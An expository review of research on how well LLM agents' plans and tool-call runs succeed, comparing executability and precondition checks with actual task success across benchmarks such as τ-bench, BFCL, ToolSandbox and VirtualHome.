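On five tasks with five attempts each, 24% of GPT-5's first plans succeeded, and 88% did after up to five rounds of feedback. Two smaller models improved from 8% to 48% and from 0% to 12%. The feedback combined precondition errors with the judge's comments, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. The judge also made mistakes, twice rejecting a tower of blocks for not being inside a box, which the task did not require.

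Gauthier and colleagues also asked 93 people to predict whether plans would succeed. Participants saw either a scan of the room or a video of the plan in the simulation. The simulation made them significantly better at spotting plans that could not be carried out, partly because it could display error messages. The improvement was not statistically significant for plans that ran to the end but might have produced the wrong result.

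Application databases are more reliable records than scene graphs, at least for facts that the application controls. An order's status is whatever the shop's database contains, so a checker doesn't need a camera or language model to estimate it. The tools' code usually contains their preconditions, as in τ-bench's shop, but it doesn't normally list their effects separately. A checker therefore has to run the tools on a copy of the database, or someone has to write the effects down. τ²-bench, a revised version of τ-bench, runs both the agent's calls and a reference solution, then compares the final databases.

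### Where each value came from

A state record can also include where each value came from. A provenance check uses that information to test whether every argument in a call came from an acceptable source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that legitimate tools can become unsafe when their arguments come from untrusted or wrongly generated values.

In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) built a system that requires the language model to point to a source for an argument instead of writing the argument itself. The source is either a passage in the conversation or a field in an earlier successful response. A program then copies the value or converts it with a fixed function, such as one that turns "next Monday" into a date. The only other values allowed are defaults the application's developer has configured.

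The system plans before it knows what the tools will return, so its state record lists only which kinds of value are available. In one example, a user wants forecasts for Paris and Nice on Monday and for Nice on Tuesday. After the Paris lookup, the record shows that a latitude is available, but not which city it belongs to. The plan therefore has only one city lookup and one date lookup for the three forecasts. During the run, the language model proposes the missing lookups for Nice and Tuesday, which brings the total to seven calls. The program accepts these additions only if the rest of the plan can still run.

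Shrestha and colleagues prove three guarantees, which they call Proposition 1. In plain words, they are:

- **Preconditions:** Whenever the system makes a call, the preconditions of that call hold in its state record. The requested results also stay in the order that the planner last set.
- **Sources:** Every argument comes from the user's words, a field of an earlier successful response or a configured default, either directly or through an approved conversion.
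- **Completion:** Every result that the system marks as complete has its own successful call, which passed a set of fixed checks and which a language model judged to meet the request.

The guarantees hold whatever the language model proposes, because ordinary code enforces them. But they do not establish that the calls are right, and Shrestha and colleagues list what remains unproved:

- The system may misread the request in the first place.
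- A cited source, conversion or default may give a wrong value, or a value that belongs to something else.
- The language model that judges results may accept a wrong one. It also runs after the call, so it cannot undo a harmful action.
- Nothing in the proof constrains what the system finally tells the user.

They have not measured how often their system misreads a request, uses a wrong source or accepts a wrong result.

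The refund of A17 would satisfy the first two guarantees. Its order number comes from the `id` field of a successful response, and the shop allows the refund. The judge might notice that A17 is not the latest order over $50, but only after the shop had paid out $80.

Provenance checks seem to help. When Shrestha and colleagues removed theirs in a test with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, scores on four benchmarks fell by 3.6 to 5.4 points, although the drop on τ²-bench retail was within the margin of error. With the full system, the model solved 61% of the retail tasks, compared with 47% for an ordinary agent. Every call in the full system's runs met the conditions of Proposition 1, but 39% of the tasks still failed. This does not give the precision of the check, because some of the failed runs may have stopped before completing the task.

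In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the arguments in three sets of correct and incorrect calls by where each value could have come from. In two comparisons, values that appeared in the visible conversation were no more likely to be correct than values from elsewhere. In one set, 75% of the visible values were correct, compared with 77% of those that matched a default in the tool's schema. In another, 82% were correct, compared with 83% of those found only in parts of the history that had been cut.

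The result was very different in the third set, where 97.5% of visible values were correct but only 45% of values with no matching source were. However, each wrong call in this set was made by changing one argument of a correct call, which could easily produce values that appear nowhere else. The percentages in all three sets depend on how many wrong calls each set contains, so they are a poor guide to error rates in normal use. They do show that a strict rule against values with no matching text would reject many correct ones, since a model sometimes has to infer a value.

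A language model cannot dependably replace such a rule. Ma, Wang and colleagues tested four judges on cases where the text containing the correct value had been cut but a wrong value remained. All four tended to score the wrong value higher.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in the tools

A developer can give the model the rules and rely on it to follow them, or build the rules into the tools so that they block every invalid step. Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026), in *Authoring for Living Worlds*, tried both. Their models wrote scenarios for several characters in the 3D world of the video game *GTA San Andreas*. Each scenario is a graph of events that a simulation engine acts out and films. Every event changes what can happen next. For example, a character who sits down at a desk occupies that seat until they stand up.

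In the first version, GPT-5 wrote each scenario in six stages, with the relevant rules in its prompts. The prompt for the most detailed stage had about 3,800 lines of rules and examples. Of 50 attempts, 45 produced a complete graph, but the engine could not run any of them. In 21 of the 45, characters broke rules about their current state, for instance by sitting down again without having stood up. Eight used slightly wrong action names, such as "LookAtWatch" instead of "LookAtTheWatch", and five had characters put down objects they had never picked up. Some scenes also required objects that the location lacked, such as a laptop in the living room.

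A repair like LexiCon's could have corrected the action names but not the state errors. Cudlenco and colleagues found that fixing one violation often invalidated later events that depended on it.

In the second version, a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, built each scenario through more than 30 tools. The tools keep the state record and offer only actions that are possible at that point. If the model requests an invalid step, they reject it and return the reason. A character's actions become part of the scenario only when the model commits the whole chain, so abandoned attempts don't change the scenario. The engine ran 20 of the 25 scenarios written this way.

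None of the five failures came from a broken rule. The engine accepted all five scenarios, then kept crashing or stalling until it ran out of retries. Cudlenco and colleagues point out that graphs from the engine's random generator suffer the same kinds of crash, although *The GEST-Engine* (2026), a technical report on the same engine, calls those graphs "executable by construction". The rules guarantee that a scenario is possible in the state record, but the engine can still fail for reasons the record does not cover.

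The stronger model had the worse result, so model quality does not explain the gap between 0 of 50 and 20 of 25. The location of the rules may explain only part of it, because the second version also let the model explore the world before planning and work on one scene at a time. Its 25 stories also came from descriptions of scenarios that the engine had already filmed, so each was known to be possible.

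Cudlenco and colleagues also used the descriptions to compare the originals with the 20 scenarios that ran. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the events and participants scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.55 for randomly chosen scenarios of the same type. When the location also had to match, the score fell to 0.63, mainly because some descriptions never named the room. The tools could ensure that a room suited a scene, but not that it was the room in the original story.

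### What the simulation assumes

A simulated run is reliable only if its state record is complete and current. If another customer buys the last replacement item between the check and the exchange, a plan that passed will fail. If the record leaves out a relevant fact, such as a refund that a colleague has already promised by phone, the check may approve a wrong step.

The preconditions also have to be right, because a missing rule lets impossible steps through and a mistaken one can block good plans. In the rules that Bui and colleagues print for their household robot, the robot can pick something up if its hand is empty and it has found some object, even if that is not the object it picks up. A plan that finds a potato and then picks up a tomato would satisfy that rule as written. Bui and colleagues also had a program infer the rules from records of which actions had succeeded, instead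 of writing them by hand. The program recovered 14 of 16 rules in the original simulator and 13 of 16 in houses it had not seen before.

Finally, errors in the simulation can be noticed only if the plan's effects are observable. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own simulation of a video game. After each step of a plan, a program compares the predicted screen with the real one and stops the plan if they differ. This comparison is harder for a refund, because the shop's database may show the payment as complete before the bank has processed it. Even with perfect information, the comparison would not catch the refund of A17, because the simulation correctly predicts that A17 will be refunded.

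## How often does a written plan that can be executed do the task?

A model can write its whole plan before any step is executed, as in the refund example, or choose each step after seeing the result of the last. Plans written in full beforehand are easier to study because a program can simulate them from start to finish. Among executable plans of this kind, the share that do the task has ranged from zero to almost 100%, depending on the tasks and on how the model came to write executable plans.

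### Household plans and human judges

The earliest figures come from Huang and colleagues, who used a simulated household called VirtualHome. They gave each model the name of a chore, such as making breakfast, and one example plan for a different chore. A program tested whether the plans for 88 chores would run in seven simulated homes. Ten people then judged, yes or no, whether the steps would complete the task.

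| Who wrote the plans | Executable | Average share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 39.4% | 29.3% |
| Codex (12 billion) | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| Codex, with translated steps | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-3, with translated steps | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| People | 100% | 70.1% |

GPT-2's plans were executable five times as often as GPT-3's, mostly because small models tended to ignore the request and copy the example, which was already executable. GPT-2's plans were also shorter, averaging 4.2 steps to GPT-3's 9.7, so they had fewer preconditions to violate. Even the 29.3% figure may overstate how well GPT-2 did, because some judges accepted answers like the single step "Go to bed", which a small model might write for the task "Go to sleep".

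GPT-3 wrote sensible instructions, but in words that the simulator didn't recognize. Huang and colleagues therefore had a second model replace each step with the most similar of the 47,522 steps that the simulator allows, before GPT-3 wrote the next one. This made most plans executable but lowered the judges' approval, partly because some steps had no good equivalent and some plans stopped too early.

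The table doesn't give the precision of the executability check, which is the share of executable plans that the judges approved. Dividing approval by executability doesn't give it either. For GPT-3 the result is almost 1,000%, because the judges approved many plans that couldn't run. For GPT-3's translated plans, average approval among the executable ones could be from about 54% to 91%, depending on how much the executable and approved plans overlap.

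To measure how many executable plans were also correct, Huang and colleagues counted a plan as correct if at least seven out of ten judges said it was. All the human-written plans ran, and 58 of the 88 were correct by this rule, so the executability check had a precision of 65.91% on these plans. A much smaller share of the models' plans were both executable and correct.

People presumably know how to do more than two thirds of ordinary chores, but they had to write these plans in a graphical interface with a fixed vocabulary, and VirtualHome lacks some of the objects and actions the chores require. The simulator's developers had earlier found that only 64% of 100 sampled human-written programs contained all the necessary steps. The threshold also lowers scores, because a plan that six of the ten judges accept counts as wrong. A model's score on this test should be compared with the human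 score of about 66%, because some apparent planning errors come from the simulator's limits or disagreement between judges.

In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022) dealt with one weakness of such judgements by showing judges each plan only up to the point where it stopped being executable. If a robot would fail to open the fridge, the plan they saw ended there. They therefore judged what the robot would have achieved, without giving plans credit for steps it would never reach.

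Raman and colleagues tested several planning methods on 100 household tasks. For half of the tasks, five people judged whether each plan was correct. One of the methods, SayCan, scores each possible action by how likely the language model thinks it is and whether the robot can carry it out. With perfect information about which actions were possible, SayCan's plans were 100% executable, but the judges rated 28.9% correct. Plans from Huang and colleagues' method were 72.5% executable and 38.2% correct. In tests on a real robot, Raman and colleagues observed that restricting SayCan to feasible actions could leave it stuck, because it scored the step that would have removed an obstacle too low.

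Their own system, CAPE, repairs a plan as it runs by telling the model which precondition failed and asking for a corrective step, so the plan isn't written entirely in advance. Its best version was 96.3% executable and 49.6% correct. Almost all of its plans ran, so the judges must have considered about half of the executable ones wrong. The judges agreed only moderately, so the exact figures are uncertain.

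Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Parsel*, found the automated check even less useful. Parsel breaks a task into small functions, has a model write several versions of each, and searches for a combination that passes a test. For household tasks, the test was whether the resulting plan would run. The search found an executable plan for all 88 tasks, as expected, since it was searching for executable plans. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that executability does not meaningfully reflect a plan's chance of completing the task, but they did not report a correlation between the two.

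Their survey somewhat supports that view. They asked people to rank Parsel's plans against plans from a method like that of Huang and colleagues, using only plans that ran, so an executability check would give them all the same score. People found Parsel's plans more accurate in 69% of comparisons.

### Training a model to write valid plans

In formal planning problems, a program can test whether the final state satisfies the goal, without human judges. Every valid plan is executable, so dividing the share of plans that are valid by the share that are executable gives the precision of the executability check, at least for the goal as written.

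In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) used such problems to test whether better training makes plans executable, makes them reach the goal, or both. They trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on 4,000 problems from each of eight domains. A domain is a family of problems with the same actions, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. The training plans had 3 to 16 actions. On new problems of the same kind, 99.8% of the model's plans were executable and 99.3% also reached the goal.

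They also tested it on problems that needed 17 to 32 actions and on two domains that the model had not been trained on. They counted a plan as executable only if it had more than three actions, since a plan that does nothing breaks no preconditions.

One change to the training shuffled the order of the actions and facts in the problem descriptions. Two others added forms of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning. In "state" chain-of-thought, the model wrote the preconditions and effects of each action. In "goal" chain-of-thought, it repeated the goal and estimated how many steps remained. The last column for each group of problems shows the share of executable plans that were valid.

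| Training | Long: executable | Long: valid | Long: precision | Unseen: executable | Unseen: valid | Unseen: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 42.3% | 34.8% | 82% | 20.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Shuffled | 48.3% | 35.0% | 72% | 75.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Shuffled, state chain-of-thought | 43.0% | 29.5% | 69% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shuffled, goal chain-of-thought | 18.7% | 12.1% | 65% | 53.4% | 5.5% | 10% |
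| Reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 41.5% | 81% | 23.0% | 12.5% | 54% |

With state chain-of-thought, every plan in the unseen domains could be executed, but none reached the goal. The model had learned to write steps whose preconditions held, which is what an executability check tests, but not to choose steps that lead to the goal. On long problems, state chain-of-thought didn't even make plans more executable than shuffling alone did. Goal chain-of-thought made the results on long problems much worse, probably because the model had to predict step counts larger than any in its training data.

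Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better outputs, was the only change that clearly raised both rates on long problems. A reward for valid plans alone would have been zero most of the time, giving the model little to learn from. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn therefore added partial credit for resembling a reference plan. If P_g is the model's plan and P_r the reference, the reward is

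R(P_g, P_r) = 1 if P_g is valid, and |LCCS(P_g, P_r)| / |P_r| otherwise

LCCS stands for "longest contiguous common subsequence", the longest unbroken run of actions that appears in both plans, and the bars denote the number of actions. If the reference plan has 20 actions and the model's invalid plan shares a run of eight with it, the reward is 8/20, or 0.4. The reward would be lower if the model's plan had other actions between those eight.

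This reward draws on a known solution to the problem, which gives it information that an executability check lacks. It also favours that solution, so an almost valid plan that takes a different approach may get little credit. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn trained the model on a tenth of the long problems and tested it on the rest. Ordinary training on the same extra problems helped less, so seeing longer plans does not explain all of the gain.

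No version of the model produced an executable plan when actions and objects were given misleading names. That result no longer describes what language models can do. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of problems on average across four test sets, two of them with disguised names, without help from a planning program.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, some of which needed more than 1,000 steps. Of the 360 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with the VAL validator but did not report how many of the failed plans were executable.

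Their results still set a lower limit on the precision of an executability check, because the share of valid plans among the executable ones can't be smaller than the share among all plans. The check would have a precision of at least 68% on Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans and at least 97% on Gemini-3-flash's plans for its easier problems. The check may contribute little to these figures, since a check that passed every plan would also reach them.

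### The formal-semantics study of 2026

The October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gives the most detailed breakdown of failures. They wrote 50 tasks in five domains, including ten tasks with no solution. They described each task to the models in ordinary language, including the requirements and effects of every action. They then used a formal version of the task, hidden from the models, to check whether each step was possible and whether the plan reached the goal.

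The study used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, all older models without special training for long reasoning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose them to test prompting methods designed for such models.

In the offline part, a model had to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. Each model tried every task with six prompting methods, for 1,200 attempts. In the online part, each model worked as an agent in three setups, for another 600 attempts. The agent could inspect the environment or act on it, one call at a time, and any impossible action ended the attempt.

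GPT-4o with chain-of-thought had the best offline result, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks. It solved 57.5% when asked directly for a plan. No prompting method produced a statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple comparisons, but with 40 solvable tasks, only large effects could have reached significance. The method that used the most tokens searched among several possible continuations. It used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the success rate of three models.

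In 360 attempts at impossible tasks, the models reported that the task was impossible only 32 times (8.9%), and 13 of these were on a single task in which a robot could never pick up a ball. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. Any plan for an impossible task is wrong, even if it runs, so including such tasks can only lower the precision of the check.

On the solvable tasks, an executability check would have caught about 91% of the offline failures, and 87% of the plans it passed would have been valid. These figures are based on the percentages published for the 960 attempts, which correspond to about 365 valid plans and 595 failures. About 530 of the failures (89%) contained a step whose preconditions did not hold, about 12 could not be parsed into a plan, and the remaining 53 or so were executable but missed the goal.

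The average hides large differences between domains:

| Domain | Executable | Valid | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 28.1% | 27.6% | 98% |
| Gripper (moving balls between rooms) | 47.9% | 46.4% | 97% |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 33.3% | 30.2% | 91% |
| Load balancing | 67.2% | 55.7% | 83% |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 41.1% | 30.2% | 73% |

The hospital tasks had rules about isolation, suitable wards and dirty beds, and a model that lost track of the patients would soon break one. In Logistics, a truck can drive to any place in its city at any time, so a plan can leave a package in the wrong place without breaking any precondition. This may explain why more of the executable Logistics plans missed the goal. But the domain alone doesn't determine the precision. In the tests of Qwen2-7B by Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, precision was only 66% on the long problems in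 a Gripper domain.

The strength of the model doesn't determine how often an executable plan is valid. With chain-of-thought, 32 of GPT-4o's 40 plans were executable, and 31 of those were valid. With a direct request, Flash-Lite wrote 18 executable plans, of which 10 were valid, while GPT-4o-mini wrote only 5, all of which were valid.

### Planning first and acting first

All four models did worse online, where GPT-4o again had the best result, 40%. This is surprising because the online agents could request the full task description, write the same plan they would have written offline, and then carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent which did this would succeed at least as often as the offline planner, provided it had enough calls. Every successful offline plan in the study was short enough to meet that condition.

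The agents could check the current state before acting, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the attempts in which they took any action, they never checked. Of the failed attempts on solvable tasks, 84% failed because the agent tried an impossible action. Some of these attempts might have succeeded if the system had let the agent recover from the error.

Overall, 33.3% of the online attempts were executable and 21.0% succeeded, so the precision was about 63%, compared with 87% offline. The two figures aren't quite comparable. An online attempt counts as executable if it contains no impossible action, even when the agent runs out of calls before finishing. In one setup, a second call to the model reviewed every proposed action, and rejected proposals also used up the budget. GPT-4o-mini had an executable run in 30% of its attempts with this setup and solved none of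 the tasks. (Benchmarks that score agents call by call raise further problems of this kind.)

### When the failures are visible

The probability f that a wrong plan passes the check was about 9% in the offline part of the formal-semantics study and about 12% for Qwen2-7B with basic training on long problems. In both cases, the models were given the goal and had to track many changing facts to reach it. Their usual mistake was to attempt a step that the current state did not allow.

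The share of executable plans (f) was 100% for SayCan with perfect information, because the method could choose only feasible steps, and for Qwen2-7B with state chain-of-thought in unseen domains. In Parsel, the search had removed all the plans that failed the check before anyone looked at the results. Once a method makes every plan executable, an executability check can no longer separate good plans from bad ones.

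The share of executable plans that also do the task varies. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, tested a range of models with four kinds of prompt. In 34% of their configurations, fewer than half of the executable plans were valid. The weaker models broke a rule with their first action in more than half of their block-stacking plans. Stronger models wrote many plans that ran to the end, but most of their other plans also failed at the first action.

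Better models make fewer of the errors that a validator can catch. In an experiment by Shrestha and colleagues, a language model wrote the plans for a tool-using system in place of the system's usual search procedure. With gpt-oss-20b, 23% of turns ended with a plan that still failed validation after one attempt at repair, compared with 4% with GPT-5 mini. The model's plans lagged furthest behind the search procedure's on tasks where one step depends on changes made by another, such as turning on a connection before sending a message. Only 17% of turns on those tasks ended in an invalid plan, and much of the gap came from plans that passed validation but made changes in the wrong order or made unnecessary ones.

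## When an agent acts step by step, how closely do executable and successful runs agree?

In the online part of the formal-semantics study, the first impossible action ended the attempt. In ordinary use, an agent usually gets an error message and continues, so a run that fails an executability check may still succeed. Researchers have to record both the check result and the outcome of every run to find out how often the two agree.

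Rezaeian and colleagues compared executability with success in 6,768 runs. In some of their experiments, most successful runs contained a failed step. In others, most runs without a failed step did not reach the goal.

### Scoring the steps and the outcome separately

Their scorer replays a finished run from the benchmark's starting state, one tool call at a time. Besides the conditions in their definition of an executable call, it checks whether the agent had obtained the information the call needs and whether the benchmark accepts the resulting change. The replay stops at the first failed call, but the benchmark's own success test covers the whole run, including anything the agent did after that call.

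A run can succeed without being executable, because an agent can recover from a failed step. For example, an agent might have to delete a contact in a task in the style of *ToolSandbox* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent with access to 34 tools talks to a simulated user. The agent first passes the contact's phone number where the tool needs a stored identifier. Both are strings, so the call fits the schema, but no contact has that identifier and the tool rejects the call without changing anything. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the right contact, so the run succeeds even though its first step failed.

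The main measures are:

- **First-error depth:** the position of the first failed call, or T + 1 if a run of T calls has none. In the example it is 1.
- **Trajectory executability rate (TER):** the share of runs with no failed call.
- **Recovery rate:** among runs with a failed call, the share that succeeded anyway.

Another score gives partial credit to runs that fail late. It divides the number of calls before the first failure by the total number of calls, so a ten-call run that first fails at the sixth call scores 5/10. The run with the deleted contact scores 0 because its first call failed, although the other two worked.

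Rezaeian and colleagues compared four kinds of agent:

- **ReAct** alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with no plan.
- **Prompt Planning** writes a plan first but doesn't have to follow it.
- **Plan-Conditioned ReAct** gets the plan as an instruction to follow, though nobody has checked it.
- **Dual-Loop** also follows a plan, but a language model reviews it first and can send it back for revision, up to a limit of five versions.

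The reviewer in Dual-Loop, which is separate from the scorer, reads a proposed plan before it is carried out and can approve a plan that later fails.

Each agent ran with GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4 Maverick on 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), 200 from ToolSandbox, and all 164 airline and retail tasks in the base set of τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Every combination of task, model and agent ran once, so the results don't show how much outcomes would vary between runs.

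### Successful runs that fail the check

Let q be the TER, s the share of executable runs that succeed, and r the recovery rate. Every successful run was either executable throughout or recovered from a failed step, so

P(success) = q·s + (1 − q)·r

Here s is the precision of the executability check, and the shortcut of dividing success by executability works only if r is zero.

Llama-4 Maverick's results on BFCL with an unchecked plan show that r can be far from zero. Only 10 of the 200 runs were executable (q = 0.05), and all 10 succeeded (s = 1). Of the other 190, 138 also succeeded (r ≈ 0.73). The overall success rate was therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.73, or 74%. The check had a precision of 100%, but using it to filter finished runs would have discarded 138 of the 148 successful ones (93%), because each contained a step that failed the check.

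This case is probably not typical. Across the three models, about 82% of Plan-Conditioned ReAct's BFCL runs with a failed step recovered, compared with about 2 of 473 for the other three agents. Rezaeian and colleagues don't explain the gap. Perhaps an agent with a plan attempts a step too early, gets an error and continues down its list, although Dual-Loop's agent also follows a plan and none of its 44 BFCL runs with a failed step recovered.

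### What recovery depends on

An agent that gets an error has to identify its type to respond correctly. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), the agent should repeat the same call after a temporary server failure and correct the call after an invalid argument, but it can only report a missing permission to the user. Models often choose the wrong response. After a temporary failure, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

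Restating the error in a new user message, with advice on what to do next, raised success on tasks with explicit errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects tool failures. The gain was 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The same method made no measurable difference on another set of 24 tasks, which included silently corrupted data as well as visible failures.

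Other studies also point to diagnosis as the difficulty. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) reports that agents regained roughly 60% to 80% of the accuracy they had lost to tool failures when they were told what was wrong with their tools. In *LH-Bench* (2026), coding agents corrected about 70% of 590 errors. They corrected more than 85% of those with structured messages like a compiler's, but only 17% of those with ambiguous configuration signals. A failed step is therefore a much worse sign when error messages are obscure than when they are clear.

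Sometimes the rejected call was the right action in the wrong form. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with altered tool schemas, including one that merged tools. Models often kept using the original tool names. When the researchers executed the intended action instead of rejecting the malformed call, Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate on the merged version rose by 69 percentage points.

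Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, studied how errors relate to success on longer tasks. Their benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 tasks, such as grading homework that students emailed, across 32 applications. The agent sees any tool errors and can continue, and a script written for each task checks the result. The best model as of October 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded 38.6% of the time and took about 20 turns per task.

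Across models, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between success rate and how often errors occurred during tool execution. They suggest that error messages may help a model learn how a tool works. Calls to tools that don't exist seemed to matter more, and the leading models made few of them. Within most models, however, runs with tool-call errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5.

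Both findings can be true. A model that explores more may make more errors and still be the better model. But any given model will tend to make more errors on the tasks it finds hard, so the lower success rate of runs with errors doesn't prove that the errors caused the failures. Together, the findings suggest that errors are a reasonable basis for deciding which of a model's runs to review first, but a poor one for ranking models.

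### Executable runs that fail

The next table gives the results of Rezaeian and colleagues for GPT-5.4. The second, third and last columns of figures below "Agent" are calculated from their published rates and counts and may be off by a point. "Agreement" is the share of all runs in which the check and the outcome match, meaning that an executable run succeeded or a run with a failed step did not.

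| Benchmark | Agent | Executable | Precision of the check | Recovered after a failed step | Successful | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | ReAct | 69% | 88% | 0 of 61 | 61% | 92% |
| BFCL | Prompt Planning | 78% | about 100% | 0 of 44 | 78% | about 100% |
| BFCL | Plan-Conditioned | 47% | about 100% | 93 of 106 | 94% | 54% |
| BFCL | Dual-Loop | 94% | about 100% | 0 of 12 | 94% | about 100% |
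| ToolSandbox | ReAct | 74% | 70% | 14 of 52 | 59% | 71% |
| ToolSandbox | Prompt Planning | 82% | 70% | 6 of 35 | 61% | 73% |
| ToolSandbox | Plan-Conditioned | 48% | 65% | 75 of 103 | 69% | 46% |
| ToolSandbox | Dual-Loop | 94% | 66% | 2 of 13 | 63% | 68% |
| Airline and retail | ReAct | 95% | 44% | 2 of 9 | 43% | 46% |
| Airline and retail | Prompt Planning | 94% | 48% | 1 of 10 | 46% | 51% |
| Airline and retail | Plan-Conditioned | 93% | 53% | 3 of 12 | 51% | 55% |
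| Airline and retail | Dual-Loop | 93% | 47% | 3 of 11 | 46% | 49% |

With Dual-Loop, 94% of runs were executable on both BFCL and ToolSandbox. Essentially all of the executable runs succeeded on BFCL, but only about two thirds did on ToolSandbox. So the chance that an executable run is right can differ greatly between benchmarks, even with the same model, the same kind of agent and the same executability rate.

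On the airline and retail tasks, knowing that a run was executable gave almost no information about whether it succeeded. Of the 164 ReAct runs, 155 were executable, but 86 or 87 of those failed, more than half of all runs. The success rate was 44% among executable runs and 43% among all runs. No agent's overall success rate exceeded 51% with any of the three models. With Llama-4 Maverick, only 21% to 26% of executable runs succeeded, depending on the agent.

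*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on 206 office tasks involving email, calendars and contacts. The best of eight configurations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 1,170 calls, 99.7% of them without an observed failure. In 94.7% of the tasks it made at least one call and had no observed failures, yet it passed only 33.5% of all tasks. Even if every pass came from one of these failure-free runs, only about 35% of those runs would have passed.

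Some EmailBench tasks needed tools or data that the agents didn't have, but this can't be the whole explanation. When Singh and colleagues excluded tasks with known problems of this kind, the pass rate on the remaining 152 was even lower, at 28.3%. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model did part of the grading and each configuration ran only once, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

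### Why the benchmarks differ

An executability check can catch a mistake only if the environment rejects it, and BFCL seems to reject most of the mistakes that agents make. Half of the sampled tasks come from categories in which a function or parameter is missing, and the scorer rejects a call for which the agent lacks the required information. An agent that guesses the missing value may therefore fail both the check and the task. The scorer also replays runs using BFCL's own evaluation rules, so the check and the test of success may not be fully independent on this benchmark.

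ToolSandbox tests more than whether tool calls execute. Each task has milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. A run that hits a minefield scores zero. In one example, GPT-4 hit a minefield by making up the current time and passing it to a tool that calculates time differences. Runs that avoid minefields are scored by how closely they match the milestones, so classing them as successes or failures requires a cut-off, such as the 0.55 in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026). A stricter cut-off would lower the precision of an executability check even if the agents did exactly the same things.

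The airline and retail tasks come from the τ-bench family, where many of the rules exist only in a policy document and a single wrong entry in the final database fails the run. However, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a run can get full marks after skipping a required confirmation. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail runs by GPT-4o and attributed 55% to wrong arguments or wrong information given to the customer, 25% to wrong decisions under the shop's rules, and 19% to requests the agent only partly completed. In one run, a customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter. The agent chose the wrong lamp from the stock list, and because that lamp was in stock, there were no grounds for a tool to reject the choice.

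*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) gives an example from the airline tasks. A customer wanted to cancel a flight only if the ticket was refundable. The agent wrongly decided that the booking was still within the 24-hour refund period, and the customer agreed to cancel on that basis. The booking tool accepted the cancellation, and the customer lost the reservation.

If missing rules cause many of these failures, adding the rules to the tools should help. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tried this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where, according to the policy, the booking software does not check the cancellation rules. They had a language model turn the policy into 16 rules, corrected two points after comparing the rules with the benchmark's reference solutions, and blocked any call that broke a rule. The agent received each refusal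 as an ordinary error message.

Without the added rules, a large open model, Qwen3-235B, succeeded in 39 of 100 runs, and 54 runs made at least one change that was not in the reference solution. With the rules, it succeeded in 54 runs, and the number with a wrong change fell to 35. None of the changes in those 35 runs broke any of the 16 rules. They were permitted actions that the task didn't call for, and more rules of the same kind would not have caught them. A smaller model, which seldom broke the policy even without the rules, did not improve.

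### Checking the plan before acting

Dual-Loop was meant to test whether reviewing a plan before running it makes the run more reliable. On BFCL and ToolSandbox, it made many more runs executable with all three models. With GPT-5.4 on BFCL, its TER was 94%, compared with 47% for Plan-Conditioned ReAct, which followed an unchecked plan. With Llama-4 Maverick, the figures were 88% and 5%.

The review had much less effect on success. On BFCL with GPT-5.4, both agents succeeded in 94% of runs. On ToolSandbox, Dual-Loop succeeded in 63% and Plan-Conditioned ReAct in 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Following a plan seems to have helped on BFCL, where plain ReAct succeeded in only 61% of runs. But reviewing the plan mainly prevented failed steps that the agent would have recovered from anyway. This can still be worthwhile if a failed call costs money or alerts a human operator.

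On the airline and retail tasks, the review did not clearly improve even executability. With GPT-5.4, there was little room for improvement, because about 95% of ReAct's runs were already executable. With Llama-4 Maverick, there was more room, since only 52% of ReAct's runs were executable, but the rate for Dual-Loop was 51%.

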